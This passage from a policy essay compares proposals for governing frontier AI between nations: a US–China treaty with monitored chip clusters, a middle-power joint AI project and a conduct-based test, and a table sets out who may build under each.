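Governments would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility, where inspectors would check how the cluster's owners used it. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty explains that both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run on site, so neither government would have to rely on the other's word.

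The treaty also restricts research, because better methods reduce the compute a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. But stopping thousands of researchers from sharing an idea is much harder than counting chips.

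This proposal deals most directly with the danger of a race, and it applies the same ban to democracies and autocracies, but it doesn't give all countries equal power. The United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus, at least at first, so Ghana could not overrule them about a training run in Accra. Members could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the facilities. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's facilities would carry the same risk of war as the sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

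Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That answer is reasonable for future systems, but the treaty would leave the careful autocracy's police with the surveillance tools they already have.

They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points out that rivals have joined forces against a common danger, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. But both countries could see the German army, and MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is less clear. Washington and Beijing could begin with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

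Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need stronger measures than testing. A coalition could therefore use a conduct test for most frontier models and seek equal limits on superintelligence.

### A coalition without the superpowers

The June cut-off gave some allies a reason to want frontier AI of their own. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what this would take for middle powers, countries with considerable wealth and influence but far less than the United States or China. The EU, Canada and Australia would start a joint company, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. The project would need about three million advanced chips and cost around $500 billion over four years, mostly public money.

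Leicht had been sceptical of such projects and expects some readers to take his plan as proof that the idea is hopeless. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably take part, because they depend on the United States for security. Washington could also offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they left. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money and resources irreversibly and in advance.

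Money is also a problem. Leicht's budget averages $125 billion a year, but Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it in AI infrastructure. The project would need less because it would not have to serve billions of customers at first. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) concludes that such countries could still build competitive models by pooling their chips, talent and data. However, its own figures show that even China has about three times as much AI computing power as the EU.

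Middle powers could instead work together on safety rules. Experts discussed this in Ottawa in June, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada doesn't have the right chips. Countries that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, have more influence.

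A middle-power coalition would make allies less dependent on Washington, but Leicht's version keeps the democracy test. He wants a group of liberal democracies, but Canada and EU member Hungary both fail V-Dem's strict test. The coalition would also add another competitor to the AI race.

### Who may build under each test

The two imaginary countries would fare very differently under these proposals.

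| Test | Who checks | The careful autocracy | The careless democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Ratings organisations or coalition members | May not build | May build |
| Conduct | A panel, if members create one | May build only if it ends AI repression | May build only if it tests its models and secures their weights |
| Joint project | The project's members | May take part if admitted, but needs approval to build alone | The same, with more influence if it is a founder |
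| Universal body | The UN, regional bodies and independent assessors | May build if its systems pass | May not deploy dangerous systems that fail |
| Equal restraint | The US, China and a technical body | May not build frontier AI | May not build frontier AI |
| Middle-power project | Participating governments | Could perhaps buy access, but not full membership | Could join if it brought money, chips or talent |

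The conduct test would at first exclude both the careful autocracy and the careless democracy, for different reasons. If it covered only safety and security, it would let the autocracy build and make the democracy wait, the reverse of the democracy test. Someone who mainly fears an accident might prefer that, but someone who mainly fears permanent tyranny would not, because good safety rules could help the ruling party reliably control the AI it uses against its critics.

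A careless democracy's own laws would matter less in a joint project, because the project would have its own safety and security rules. This protection would be weak if that country held 52% of the votes. Its allies could stop it from deploying a model against their wishes, but it could still decide many routine questions about budgets and staff.

A democracy test also gives the careful autocracy no credit for its safety rules and the careless democracy no reason to adopt any. Under a conduct test, the careless democracy could qualify by passing a testing law and securing its laboratories, perhaps within a year or two. The careful autocracy would have to stop using AI to watch the party's critics, and its leaders might rather give up frontier AI.
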